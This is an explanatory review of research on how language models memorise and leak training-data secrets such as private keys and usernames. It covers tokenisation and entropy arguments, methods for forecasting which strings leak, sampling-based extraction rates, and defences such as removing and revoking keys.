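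The researchers propose, but did not test, a defence that adds invented keys and usernames that are easy to learn, so that models memorise those instead of the real ones. This might help by making it harder for an attacker to tell which keys are real. It could also backfire, because Speicher and colleagues found that models memorised random strings faster after learning others.

### Leaks that may not be memorised

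The experiment also has no model trained without the secrets, so it gives no estimate of p_out. This hardly matters for a random key that appears nowhere else in the prompt or the pretraining data, but it matters a great deal for a username, which often also appears in a comment naming the author, in a folder path and in an email address. The attack removes the code next to the target but can leave these clues in place.

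Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, show how much such clues can contribute. They tested three language models in 32 languages, giving each the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number in its training data. They measured the longest run of characters found in both the prompt and the target, as a fraction of the target's length. For the largest model, this overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

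When the overlap was below one half, the models recovered almost no addresses. With a high overlap, they could also complete addresses that were not in their training data. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier research greatly overestimated memorisation of personal data.

That conclusion goes a little too far if it means that a model has not memorised a string with strong clues, because a model can store an address that it could also have guessed. Luo and colleagues also studied pretraining on web pages, not fine-tuning, whereas Yang and colleagues showed their models each file ten times. Still, the usernames at the top of the leak table are the strings most likely to have been copied or guessed.

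Yang and colleagues had set aside 900 files for testing, about 150 for each kind of string. Running the same attack on those files would have taken little extra work and shown how often a model produces a username that was not in its fine-tuning data. Attacking the six models before fine-tuning would have shown how many of the 1,200 strings of each kind they could already complete.

### Two findings about hardness

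In the experiments on applicant files, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorised secrets more when the secrets were harder to derive. Yang and colleagues found that secrets that are harder to fit leak less. The two results are compatible, because a model can leak a hard-to-derive secret only if it has stored it, and it has mostly failed to store the secrets that are hard to fit.

The keys with the lowest average confidence during training were the least likely to leak, but in research on images, low-confidence examples tended to be the most memorised. In *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) looked for a substitute for the memorisation score that takes less compute, to help remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained network. One candidate was confidence averaged over training, the same statistic that Yang and colleagues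 use. Its rank correlation with the memorisation score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed order.

The explanation lies in which of the two probabilities varies. An image classifier ends up fitting nearly all of its training images, so p_in is close to one for almost every image and differences in the score come from p_out. An atypical image has a low p_out, and the network also takes longer to learn it, which lowers its average confidence. With random keys, p_out is close to zero for every key, and differences in the score come from p_in. Some invented numbers illustrate this:

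| Example | Confidence over training | p_out | p_in at the end | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Atypical photograph | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Key the model stores | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Key the model fails to store | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Lower confidence goes with a higher score among the photographs but a lower score among the keys. If someone took the rule that low confidence means high memorisation from the image experiments and used it to look for dangerous keys, they would pick out the safest ones.

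Feldman's argument applies to the first three rows, where the learner fits the example. It doesn't predict the fourth, because his ideal learner can fit anything. Two-thirds of the keys in Yang and colleagues' experiment seem to belong in that row, since the model's confidence in them stayed below 0.1 for ten epochs.

The ranking of the six kinds does agree with a different part of the theory, which says a learner gains more from memorising personal identifiers than private keys. Usernames, names and email addresses leaked more than keys. But they are also easier to guess and often shorter, and without an estimate of p_out the experiment can't separate these explanations.

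Longer training would help separate the two kinds of hardness. If Yang and colleagues trained well beyond ten epochs, many of the hard keys would probably become ambiguous and begin to leak, unless LoRA trains too few parameters to store them. The keys would be no easier to derive, but the model would have had time to fit them.

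## How the splitting of text into tokens affects which keys are memorised

Two random keys can appear equally often, in similar code, and still differ in how easily a model fits them. One possible reason is that models read keys as tokens rather than character by character, and the program that splits the text, called a tokeniser, cuts some keys into more tokens than others. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes some random-looking secrets among the easiest strings for a code model to memorise.

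### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which began as a way of compressing text. Developers run it on a sample of text before they train the model. The algorithm starts with single characters as tokens, then repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "key" six times, "to" four times, "keys" three times and "token" twice. The first three steps are:

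| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k + e | 11 | ke |
| 2 | ke + y | 9 | key |
| 3 | t + o | 6 | to |

The tokeniser now splits "token" into "to", "ke" and "n". It splits the random string "Rkey7to" into four tokens because the string happens to contain two common fragments. The string "Rkye7ot" has the same characters in a different order and is no harder to guess, but it takes seven tokens.

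Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them taken from ordinary code and prose. In an example from Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek Coder's tokeniser splits a 21-character piece of a secret into 17 tokens. Fourteen are single characters, and the others are "xo", "vu" and the English word "cut". A line of ordinary code nearly 60 characters long also takes 17 tokens.

### Entropy per character and per token

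Until now, entropy has meant the uncertainty about a whole string. Chen and colleagues use it for the average uncertainty about one piece, either a character or a token, drawn at random from a pool:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the share of the pool made up of piece x. A pool of four equally common tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. With k different tokens, the entropy can't exceed log₂ k, and it reaches that limit only if all of them are equally common. Dividing H by log₂ k gives the normalised entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even pool.

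The researchers sampled 240,000 sequences from the training data of OLMo-1B, an open language model, and found 847 that the model reproduced perfectly. They judged by eye that 102 of these were secrets. They then calculated the entropy of several pools:

| Pool | Distinct tokens | Entropy per token | Normalised entropy per token | Entropy per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 102 secret-like sequences | 1,047 | 8.08 | 0.806 | 6.09 |
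| The other 745 reproduced sequences | 2,897 | 7.33 | 0.637 | 4.97 |
| All text not labelled as secret | 47,945 | 11.18 | 0.719 | 4.74 |

The secrets have higher entropy per character than other text but lower entropy per token. Chen and colleagues call this "gibberish bias" and conclude that such secrets should be easier to memorise than average text.

The reversal occurs because tokenisation raised the entropy of other text much more than that of secrets, which rose from 6.09 bits per character to 8.08 bits per token. Ordinary tokens are often whole words, and there are far more words than letters. Comparing entropy per token therefore means comparing short pieces of secrets with long pieces of ordinary text.

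### The link between entropy and memorisation

The conclusion that low entropy makes secrets easier to memorise rests on a relation that Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*. They gave a model the first 100 tokens of a training sequence and compared the 50 tokens it produced next with the real ones. They measured the difference by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so a distance of zero means perfect reproduction. They excluded sequences whose continuation overlapped heavily with the prompt, since the model might have copied the continuation from there.

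For individual sequences, entropy and edit distance had a correlation of only about 0.6. The researchers then put all the sequences with a distance of zero into one pool, all those with a distance of one into another, and so on, and calculated one entropy for each pool. For OLMo-1B, the correlation rose to 0.972, and the fitted line was

entropy = 7.07 + 0.083 × edit distance.

The relation held less tightly when they divided the data by subject, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.91.

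Much of the improvement comes from averaging. High-entropy and low-entropy sequences within each pool cancel out, so the pools can lie close to a line even when the individual sequences are widely scattered. Huang and colleagues say that their method can't predict whether a model will memorise an individual sequence, which is what a key's owner needs to know.

The relation may also depend more on how predictable a text is than on memorisation. The researchers repeated the procedure with a larger model, OLMo-2, on about 2,000 sequences from a newer benchmark that the model had not trained on. The correlation was 0.965, slightly higher than the 0.945 for that model's own training data. A model can't have memorised text it never saw, so the relation must partly reflect how predictable different texts are. However, the slope and intercept differed between the two datasets, and Huang and colleagues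 use the intercept to judge whether a model trained on a dataset. But without an estimate of p_out, a short edit distance may mean either that the model memorised the text or that it could have guessed it.

The line also fits worst for perfectly reproduced sequences, where Chen and colleagues need it most because all 102 secrets come from that pool. *Entropy-Memorization Law* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that these sequences lay well off the line for both models tested.

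### The effect of a small pool

The 102 secret-like sequences contain at most 5,100 tokens, because the model produced 50 for each, while the pool of other text contains more than ten million. The secrets have only 1,047 distinct tokens, so even if all of these had been equally common, their entropy would have been log₂ 1,047, or 10.03 bits, which is below the 11.18 bits for other text.

When entropy is normalised for the number of distinct tokens in each pool, the tokens of secrets are spread more evenly than those of other text (0.806 against 0.719). This counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation that secrets have low entropy because a few short tokens are very common and many longer ones are rare.

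Huang and colleagues could reply that they also found that normalised entropy falls as edit distance rises, with a correlation of −0.906 for OLMo-2. Higher normalised entropy therefore goes with better reproduction, so both measures seem to indicate that models memorise secrets easily.

But a small pool can produce both results by itself. A single sequence of 50 different tokens has an entropy of log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, which is very low, and a normalised entropy of 1, the highest possible. By both measures it looks easy to memorise, whatever it contains. A fairer comparison would draw 102 ordinary sequences at random, calculate their entropy, and repeat this many times.

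Pool size may also account for some of the original relation. Few sequences come close to perfect reproduction, so the pools at short distances are much smaller than the pools at long distances. Huang and colleagues found that the fitted line became unstable when the whole sample had fewer than 1,500 sequences. In the smallest samples, the predicted entropy at a distance of zero fell to about −6 bits, although entropy can't be negative. Drawing the same number of tokens from every pool would show how much of the slope remains without differences in pool size.

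The perfectly reproduced sequences allow a comparison between pools closer in size. Among them, the secrets had a higher entropy than the other sequences, 8.08 against 7.33, even though there were only about a seventh as many secrets. If lower entropy made text easier to memorise, these secrets would be harder to memorise than the other text. The normalised values, 0.806 and 0.637, imply the opposite, so the two measures no longer agree.

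### Leak rates and individual strings

Because every labelled secret came from the memorised set, the experiment can't show what share of secrets the model memorised. Secret-like sequences made up 12 per cent of the perfect reproductions. Whether this is high depends on how common they were among all 240,000 sequences, which the researchers did not count because there were too many to label by hand. Two invented totals show how much this matters:

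| Secret-like sequences in the sample | Share of them reproduced | Share of other sequences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| 29,000 | 0.35% | 0.35% |

The true total is probably well below 29,000, since it would be surprising if one sequence in eight looked like a key. Chen and colleagues could therefore reply that random-looking strings are overrepresented among the sequences the model reproduced. This is a better argument than the one from entropy, but repetition could explain the overrepresentation just as well. A checksum or part of an encoded image also looks random, and the same one may appear in hundreds of files. Counting the copies of each of the 102 strings would help to show which explanation is right.

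Studies of individual sequences give little support to the idea that gibberish is easy to memorise. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) measured the complexity of each training sequence by compressing it with a standard program and dividing the compressed length by the original length. Models reproduced simpler sequences more accurately, and after fewer repetitions, than complex ones. Some of that advantage may come from guessing, because a model can easily continue a repetitive text it has never seen.

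Duan and colleagues also report that models retained some complex sequences after apparently seeing them once. Some of these seemed forgotten in one saved version of a model but returned in a later one without the model seeing them again. However, they counted another text as a repeat only if it matched for at least 30 tokens. Their examples include an automated message from a chat channel and a website disclaimer, both of which, unlike a random key, may have had looser variants elsewhere in the data.

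Compressibility doesn't help rank keys against each other. Random characters contain no pattern for a compression program to use, so two keys in the same format will compress by nearly the same amount.

### What tokenisation leaves unchanged

A string of 36 characters drawn at random from 62 letters and digits has about 214 bits of entropy. (Chen and colleagues use GitHub's access tokens as their example, but by GitHub's count those have only 178 bits.) Splitting the string into tokens is reversible, so the total entropy stays the same. The average is about 6 bits per token if each character is its own token, and 7.4 bits if the string splits into 29 tokens.

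Tokenisation therefore can't make a random key easier to derive. It can only affect how easily the model fits the key during training.

### Why some keys might still be easier to store

A model needs fewer correct predictions to reproduce a key that is split into fewer tokens. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, it will produce a 36-token key about 16 per cent of the time and a 29-token key about 23 per cent of the time. This assumes that the model learns long tokens as well as short ones, which it may not, because each long token carries more information.

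Experiments with random letters make that assumption plausible. Speicher and colleagues found that models memorised strings faster when each token had higher entropy, which is the opposite of what the inference about gibberish requires, and more slowly when the strings had more independent tokens. These findings suggest that a key is memorised faster if it splits into fewer, less predictable tokens. Dividing a string into several shorter training examples did not change the speed, so the total number of random tokens seems to matter more than the length of each piece. However, each letter was a single token, so the experiments did not compare different ways of splitting the same kind of key.

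The best evidence that vocabulary size affects memorisation comes from small models trained several years ago. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) trained models to reproduce random labels given to pairs of sentences. One type of model fitted about 87 per cent of the labels with a vocabulary of 611 tokens and more than 98 per cent with 18,336. Models trained on questions and answers also recalled more answers when the vocabulary was larger. These effects remained when the researchers kept the number of parameters roughly constant.

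Kharitonov and colleagues found that larger vocabularies also helped models memorise random strings, so the removal of redundancy from ordinary language couldn't explain the effect. Doubling the vocabulary with interchangeable copies of existing tokens, which leaves the number of tokens in the text unchanged, produced a different pattern. They concluded that shorter sequences were probably an important cause. However, they compared whole vocabularies and did not test whether a model more readily memorises the strings that a given vocabulary shortens.

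Chen and colleagues also predict that larger vocabularies will make secrets leak more. They built three new tokenisers for StarCoder2 and calculated the entropy per token of the same secrets:

| Vocabulary size | Secrets | Other text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,367 | 6.93 | 9.14 | 0.759 |
| 62,280 | 7.08 | 9.36 | 0.756 |
| 93,987 | 7.15 | 9.58 | 0.746 |

With a larger vocabulary, the ratio falls slightly, but the entropy of the secrets rises. By their interpretation of entropy, this should make the secrets harder to memorise, though less so than other text. They trained no models with these tokenisers, so the prediction about leakage is untested. It may still be right, for the reason Kharitonov and colleagues suggest.

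The familiarity of a key's tokens could also affect whether it is memorised. A token such as "cut", which appears in many contexts, may be easier for a model to store than an arbitrary run of characters. Unfamiliar tokens might instead help the model to track its position in a key. Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment gives some support to this second possibility, since the planted strings with rare tokens were the most exposed. The real keys that Nie and colleagues recovered from StarCoder2 had longer tokens than the keys the model made up, but this may only reflect how a model makes up keys.

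As a defence, Chen and colleagues propose splitting secrets into single characters, or removing tokens that occur mainly in gibberish. Splitting a key into more pieces might make it harder to memorise, but they did not train a model to test this. It also requires software that can recognise secrets, and a developer with such software could delete them from the training data instead.

Tokenisation could add something that Feldman's theory lacks, because his ideal learner can fit any label, however many steps that takes. Huang and colleagues suggest that his theory could explain the relation they found, but it is unlikely to help with private keys. The theory is about whether a kind of example will recur, and a private key is no more likely to recur in new code if it has 29 tokens instead of 36.

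For now, the number of tokens in a key is a reasonable guess at what predicts memorisation, and it is fairly easy to test. Researchers could generate thousands of random keys in one format, choose those that split into unusually few or unusually many tokens, and plant them equally often in similar training files. The keys would be equally hard to derive, so a consistent difference in extraction would show that the split affects how well a model stores them.

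## How well individual leaks can be forecast

Researchers can predict, within limits, which kinds of secrets a model will leak more often. Strings with many copies in the training set leak more than strings with few, and usernames leaked about three times as often as keys in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Predicting which individual keys will leak is much harder, especially before training ends. Most attempts have used ordinary text or images, so their accuracy on secrets is unknown.

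Precision and recall measure the quality of a forecast. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of memorised strings that received a warning. Recall usually matters more to a developer, because a missed secret can end up in an expensive finished model, while a false alarm may waste a cheap trial run.

### Smaller models and early checkpoints

The most direct method is to train a small model on the same data and assume the large one will memorise the same strings. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tests this on the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. A sequence counts as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. The paper also tests predictions from checkpoints, versions of the large model saved partway through training.

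The table shows how well each method predicted what the finished 12-billion-parameter model memorised. It also shows roughly how much computing each method needed, as a share of the computing needed to train that model.

| Basis of the forecast | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished model, 1 billion | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
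| Finished model, 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Checkpoint after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Checkpoint after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Checkpoint after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a small model memorises a sequence, the large one almost certainly will too, but a small model's failure to memorise a sequence is only weak evidence that the large one won't. Even the 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 45 per cent of what the large model memorised.

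A developer who intends to train the large model anyway gets its checkpoints at almost no extra cost. For the same amount of computing, though, a smaller finished model did at least as well. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a call for more research on how training shapes models, describe the 2023 result the other way round, with checkpoints as the better predictor. That doesn't fit these figures, which correct an error that had inflated the recall of checkpoints in an earlier draft. (The comparison is rough, because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences.)

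A checkpoint also can't be used to predict whether the model will memorise a secret it hasn't yet seen. The 2023 paper therefore suggests putting sensitive data at the start of training, assuming that position doesn't affect memorisation. Wei and colleagues found that it does for planted texts, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) finds the same for ordinary training data. Little memorisation of keys at the start is therefore poor evidence about any that remain near the end.

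Small models are probably even worse at predicting which rare strings a large model will memorise. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the sequences memorised by Pythia models into three categories. "Recitation" covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data, "reconstruction" covers simple repeating or counting patterns, and "recollection" covers the rest. The 70-million-parameter model memorised 18,468 recollection sequences, and the 12-billion-parameter model memorised 249,733. Even if the large model memorised all 18,468, the small model's recall could be no higher than 7 per cent for recollection, compared with 23 per cent for recitation. For a model with a billion parameters, the limits are 42 per cent for recollection and 56 per cent for recitation. A key that appears in one file falls under recollection, the category where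 small models miss the largest share of what the large model memorises.

Tracking the loss on a sequence, instead of waiting for exact reproduction, might improve forecasts. Eichin and colleagues saw the loss on memorised sequences fall early, which might warn of a leak well before a model can reproduce the string, but they did not test how many false alarms this signal would produce.

### Features of the text

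Prashanth and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether Pythia had memorised a sequence. The classifiers used the number of copies, the number of similar passages, the frequency of the tokens, how well the text compressed, whether it followed a template, and its perplexity (e raised to the model's average loss per token). Separate classifiers for each category predicted better overall than a single classifier, but precision was low for recollection, so many warnings about rare sequences were wrong.

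A developer couldn't use these classifiers before training, because they rely on perplexity from a trained model. The objection to Yang and colleagues' confidence measure also applies to perplexity, because perplexity is so close to the outcome it is meant to predict.

Some of the other features are available in advance. Additional copies of a sequence made memorisation more likely up to about five copies, after which they made little difference. A rare sequence was more likely to be memorised if it contained no rare tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk found the opposite with planted strings, but they measured whether a model showed any trace of a string, whereas exact reproduction requires the model to get every token right.

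An unusual prompt also made memorisation more likely, probably because it had only one continuation in the training data. Zhao and colleagues similarly see a warning sign when a key recurs across repositories or appears beside distinctive text, such as the web address of a service. Nearby text is a useful sign only if it is specific to one project, since many different keys can follow the same variable name.

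A developer counting copies of a key should search for the key itself. Prashanth and colleagues counted matching runs of 32 tokens, and by that method a 20-token key pasted into ten otherwise different files would look like ten rare sequences.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a classifier on a model's internal representations to predict which tokens the model has memorised, with an accuracy of about 80 per cent or more per token. If its errors were independent, a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy would judge every token of a 20-token key correctly only about 1 per cent of the time.

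### Difficulty during training

Other methods look for examples that a model finds difficult while it is still learning. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, start from Feldman's idea that a model has to memorise examples whose labels it can't predict. They pause training once the median loss has fallen by 95 per cent, when the model has learned the simple patterns but hasn't yet memorised the examples it will eventually memorise. They then measure how well the model's internal representation x of each example fits its label y:

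PSMI(x, y) = average over random directions θ of log [p(θᵀx, y) / (p(θᵀx) p(y))]

Pointwise sliced mutual information (PSMI) is positive when an example's representation and label occur together more often than they would by chance. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that PSMI averages zero for outliers with random labels and is positive for other examples. They therefore predict that the model will memorise any example with a score of zero or less.

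The method was tested on three seven-billion-parameter models, with memorisation defined by membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether an example was in the training data. It found many more of the memorised examples than an adapted version of the 2023 method and was 50 times faster.

The method would be little help in ranking keys by how likely they are to leak. If we treat a random key as the label of the code around it, no representation of that code can predict it. Every random key should therefore score about zero, and the method would flag them all. It detects strings that are hard to derive, but random keys differ from one another in how well the model fits them.

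Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, tracked how vulnerable individual images were to membership inference over 400 epochs of training. Images that models found harder to learn generally became more vulnerable. In one network, a measure of the model's uncertainty about an image had a correlation of 0.916 with how quickly the image became vulnerable. By epoch 150, the researchers could identify more than 70 per cent of the images that would be vulnerable at the end of training.

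That is a recall of over 0.7, but the paper doesn't report how many other images the method would have flagged at the same point. The result is good evidence that the risk develops early, but forecasting it this way takes a lot of computing. The method tracks each image across 20 models, and training them for 150 of 400 epochs takes as much computing as seven and a half complete runs.

A method that takes much less computation uses information a developer can collect during ordinary training. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) recorded the loss on each of 25,000 images after every epoch. They ranked the images by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of each image's losses. To check the ranking, they ran a strong membership inference attack, which required 256 additional models and identified 2,435 vulnerable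 images.

Of the 250 images ranked highest, 92 per cent were vulnerable, compared with 21 per cent when the researchers ranked images by final loss alone. The method's top 250 included only 9 per cent of all the vulnerable images. Of its top 1,250, 76 per cent were vulnerable, and these made up 39 per cent of all the vulnerable images. The method needs a record of the whole training run, so it can guide a decision about releasing a model but not one about training it. It also produces only a ranking, and Pollock and colleagues have no reliable way to choose the score above which an image counts as vulnerable.

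Their results also show why both kinds of hardness matter. Among images with a high loss early in training, 29 per cent were vulnerable if the model later fitted them well and 12 per cent if it did not. Across all images in this comparison, 5 per cent were vulnerable.

On keys, however, the same ranking could go badly wrong. Suppose that during fine-tuning the total loss on one key falls from 120 to 40, while the loss on another, which the model had already seen in pretraining, falls from 2 to 0.1. The first key has the wider range of losses, but the model would produce it about four times in 10¹⁸ attempts, compared with about 90 per cent of the time for the second. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real problem, because the keys that leaked most from StarCoder2 were mostly ones whose probability was high and steady throughout fine-tuning.

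### Differences between training runs

Even an ideal method can't always give a definite answer, because training involves chance. Suppose each of 1,000 keys has a 10 per cent chance of being memorised in any run. Two runs will each memorise about 100 keys, but only about ten will be memorised in both. Using the first run to forecast which keys the second memorises would therefore give a recall of only about 10 per cent, even with the same data and model size. The best possible forecast would assign every key a 10 per cent risk.

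It is unclear how closely real keys resemble this example, but some evidence suggests that runs can differ greatly. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models trained identically except for random choices. The models' predictions became similar early in training and then diverged sharply. Larger models later grew more alike, but the smallest never did. The models also agreed less on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones. This suggests that small trial models are a particularly unreliable guide to rare strings, although the researchers compared predictions in general, not memorised sequences.

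*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removes memorised sequences from the training data, repeats the pretraining, and finds that the new model can still complete some of them. The number of sequences completed was fairly stable across repeated runs, but the overlap between runs was not very high. A developer may therefore be able to predict how many strings a model will reproduce without knowing which ones. This evidence is indirect because the models had not trained on exact copies of these sequences.

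The Pythia models were also all trained on the data in the same order, which removes one source of variation. A developer who shuffles the data between a trial run and the main one might see lower recall than the table shows.

Biderman and colleagues, writing in 2026, still list the prediction of which specific sequences a large model will memorise as an open problem.

### What a single completion misses

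The accuracy of a forecast also depends on what counts as a leak. Most of the experiments on text use greedy decoding and try each prompt once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that this can miss passages that sampling would extract. In one example, the largest Pythia model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked it second, so greedy decoding left the passage there and never returned to it. With sampling, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole 50-token passage, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

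If q is the probability that one sample contains the string, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a chance of p, an attacker therefore needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

| Probability per sample (q) | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 14 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 23,000 |

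Repeated attempts are a realistic threat with keys, because an attacker can test each candidate by trying to use it.

Hayes and colleagues applied this measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the rate reached 9.04 per cent with enough samples. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. Lucky guesses explain little of the increase. With 500,000 attempts, 4.4 per cent of the training emails had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 per cent of emails the model had never seen.

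The choice of test can change which model looks safer. Greedy decoding extracted more from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model than from a GPT-Neo model of similar size, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

The precision and recall of small models and checkpoints therefore measure how well they predict a fairly narrow outcome. The large Pythia model might produce some of the sequences it supposedly had not memorised if it were sampled a few dozen times, so some predictions counted as false alarms may have been correct. The small models and checkpoints may also have missed more sequences than the figures show.

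*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that developers can calculate the probability a model gives to each sequence instead of drawing thousands of samples. A developer with a finished model and a list of known secrets can therefore measure each secret's risk of leaking directly, without a forecast. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) treats a 50-token string as high-risk if its probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. It also compares that probability with how likely the string is in general, which helps exclude default passwords and other easy guesses.

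A low probability of leaking a secret applies only to the prompt the developer tested. Other prompts might still extract it, as Schwarzschild and colleagues warn about their planted codes.

### How often a warning is right

Suppose a predictor catches 80 per cent of the keys that will leak and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. These invented figures would be impressive for real keys. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 2.3 per cent of attempts to extract a key from a fine-tuned code model succeeded. At that rate, 230 of every 10,000 keys would leak. The predictor would catch 184 of these but also flag about 489 keys that don't leak, so only about 27 per cent of its warnings would be right.

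The result depends heavily on the model. The other rows of this table use the lowest and highest leak rates for keys among the six models:

| | Leaks per 10,000 keys | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 42 | 34 | 8 | 498 | 6% |
| All six models | 230 | 184 | 46 | 489 | 27% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 617 | 494 | 123 | 469 | 51% |

The predictor is equally good in each row, but its warnings are about eight times as likely to be right for StarCoder2 as for CodeLlama. A developer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the overall leak rate to judge a warning about one key. Yang and colleagues made only one attempt per key on each model, so an attacker who made many attempts would probably find more keys.

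A precision of 27 per cent can still be useful, because a flagged key is about 12 times as likely to leak as an average one. If a security team has time to deal with only 673 of the 10,000 keys, choosing the flagged ones covers 184 of the leaks, whereas choosing at random would cover about 15. But the 9,327 unflagged keys still include 46 that will leak, about 1 in 200.

### Removing, revoking and ranking

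There is a strong case for removing all detected private keys before training. A private key is almost never useful in new code, so deleting one that would not have leaked does the model very little harm. Ranking the keys first only adds work and leaves some of the dangerous ones in the data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, recommends masking every detected secret and then testing what the trained model still reveals, because no detector is perfect. A forecast based on detected keys can't cover the ones the detector missed.

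Differentially private training, which *PrivCode* (2025) applies to code generation, doesn't depend on finding the secrets, but it can reduce accuracy on rare examples.

Revoking a key makes every copy of it useless. The owner of a published key should revoke it whatever the forecast, because anyone who finds the original file can use the key without querying a model. A company with thousands of keys in private code has more choice. If replacing a key costs $20 and dealing with a leaked one costs $10,000, replacement is worthwhile for any key with a leak risk above 0.2 per cent. In the example with 10,000 keys, even those without a warning have a risk of about 0.5 per cent, so the company should replace them all and use the forecast only to decide which to replace first.

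Ranking matters more when replacement is difficult or impossible. A key built into thousands of devices may take months to change, and nobody can revoke a person's name. Memorising email addresses and usernames is also more useful for predicting new code, so removing all of them could make a model less accurate. A developer might therefore remove only the strings at highest risk and test the model again. Retesting matters because, as Pollock and colleagues point out, earlier research found that removing the most vulnerable examples can make some of the remaining ones more vulnerable, even though the overall risk falls.
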